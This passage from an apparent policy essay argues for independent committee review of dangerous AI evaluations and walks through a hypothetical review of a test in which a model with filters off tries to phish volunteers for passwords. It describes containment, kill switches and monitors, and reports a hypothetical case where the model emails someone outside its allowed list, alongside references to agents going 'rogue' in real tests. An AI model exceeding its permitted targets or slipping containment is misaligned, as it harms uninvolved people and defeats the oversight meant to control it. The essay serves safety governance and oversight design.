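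190 × 1 + 10 × (1 + 5 × 20) = 1,200 hours

or roughly eight months of one person's work. These are invented figures, but even several times that amount would be small for a frontier developer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of whatever it monitors, and it has accepted long delays to its largest run. The waiting time matters more than the cost. A committee could agree to answer within a week, and approve standard test designs once for repeated use.

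A harder problem is finding people who understand the experiments. Members of an ordinary IRB know about consent forms and blood draws. The chairs surveyed by Shah and colleagues disagreed about what counts as minimal risk even in familiar procedures like these, and they would presumably disagree more about cyber ranges. Very few people have run a large evaluation of AI agents, and most of them work for the organisations that a committee would review. The testers can write the risk analysis, as Bernabe and colleagues suggest for drug trials, and a security engineer from another organisation can try to find flaws in it, so the committee doesn't have to discover every danger itself. Members without technical training can still ask useful questions, such as why the agent needs to be able to send email.

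That shortage of people also produces conflicts of interest. A reviewer from a rival company may want to slow a competitor down, while an independent evaluator may hope for the next contract. Governments have conflicts too, since they may want a powerful hacking tool as well as a safe one. Disclosure and recusal help, and it would be easy to copy the rule that biosafety committees have two outside members. No arrangement will remove every conflict, but a reviewer with a mild conflict is still a better choice than the experimenter, who has the strongest one.

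The most serious objection is that strict review could push experiments to less careful places. Suppose that review halves the risk of every experiment that stays, while those that move elsewhere become ten times as risky as before. If a share *s* moves, the total risk compared with having no review is

(1 − *s*) × 0.5 + *s* × 10

The total stays the same when *s* is about 5%, so review makes the world more dangerous if more than one experiment in 19 moves. The break-even share could be much larger under less lopsided assumptions, but it is clearly a mistake to judge a committee only by the experiments it sees.

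The developer of a closed model can require an independent review wherever a tester works, because the tester needs the developer's cooperation to get the newest model with its filters off. The developer could still avoid review of its own experiments by moving them to another country or calling them something else. A review requirement doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test at home. A government could at most regulate what people do with those models.

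Together, these objections support in-house screening for the many harmless tests, an independent committee for the few dangerous ones, and a licence that gives the committee's refusal some force. None of them supports leaving the decision with the team that wants the result.

### How one proposal might pass through review

This example is hypothetical, because no committee of this kind exists for AI experiments. A testing company wants to know whether an unreleased model could talk office workers into giving up their passwords. It plans 200 attempts by email, with the model's filters off, on employees of a firm whose management has agreed. The model will have live internet access to research the employees, and the testing company wants to publish every message that worked.

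At the screening stage, the company fills in a short form stating whether the model can reach anybody outside the test, whether any safeguards are off, and whether a thief would want what the test produces. All three answers are yes here, and any one of them is enough to send the proposal to the full committee. SACHRP's trigger of more than minimal risk to outsiders would also send it there.

The committee then considers each part separately. It accepts that the filters must be off, for the same reason as in a cyber evaluation. It rejects the choice of targets, because management can give permission for the firm's computers but can't consent to deception on behalf of its staff. The company has to recruit 200 volunteers instead and tell them that someone will try to trick them in the next three months. The volunteers are research participants, so an ordinary research ethics committee must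 also review that part.

Volunteers who expect a trick will be more suspicious than ordinary workers, so the test will understate the model's ability. The company can partly correct for this by sending half of the volunteers messages written by a professional human tester and comparing the results. The model uses a saved copy of public web pages about the volunteers instead of the live internet, and the mail server delivers only to addresses on the list. The company may publish the success rate and advice for defenders, and vetted researchers can ask to see the messages.

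Before the first run, the company and the committee agree on what will stop the test. A run ends if the model tries to write to an address that isn't on the list, and every run ends if a message gets out or the monitoring fails. Someone outside the project team holds the switch and can use it without first working out what happened. In July AISI had to rely on general network monitoring, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so the committee asks for monitoring built for this test. It would prefer a system that can block an action before the model carries it out, like the one at Anthropic described in Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The company also has to show that the switch works by staging a fake breach.

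In the third week, a message reaches a volunteer's sister, whose address the model found on a saved page. The monitor stops all runs. The company tells the committee the same day and contacts the sister, who had thought her brother was in trouble. It also warns other laboratories that use the same mail server, and publishes an account of the incident once it knows the cause.

To restart, the company has to explain how the message got through and fix the fault. It then replays the situation on a sealed copy of the system, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The committee asks for 300 replays without an escaped message. If the replays were independent, that would put the failure rate below about 1% by the rule of three. Because the replays share one server and one model, they aren't independent, so the committee also has an outside engineer attack the mail filter. The committee decides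 whether to lift the pause, and its approval covers only this version of the model. If nobody can find the cause, the approval lapses and the company has to propose a different design.
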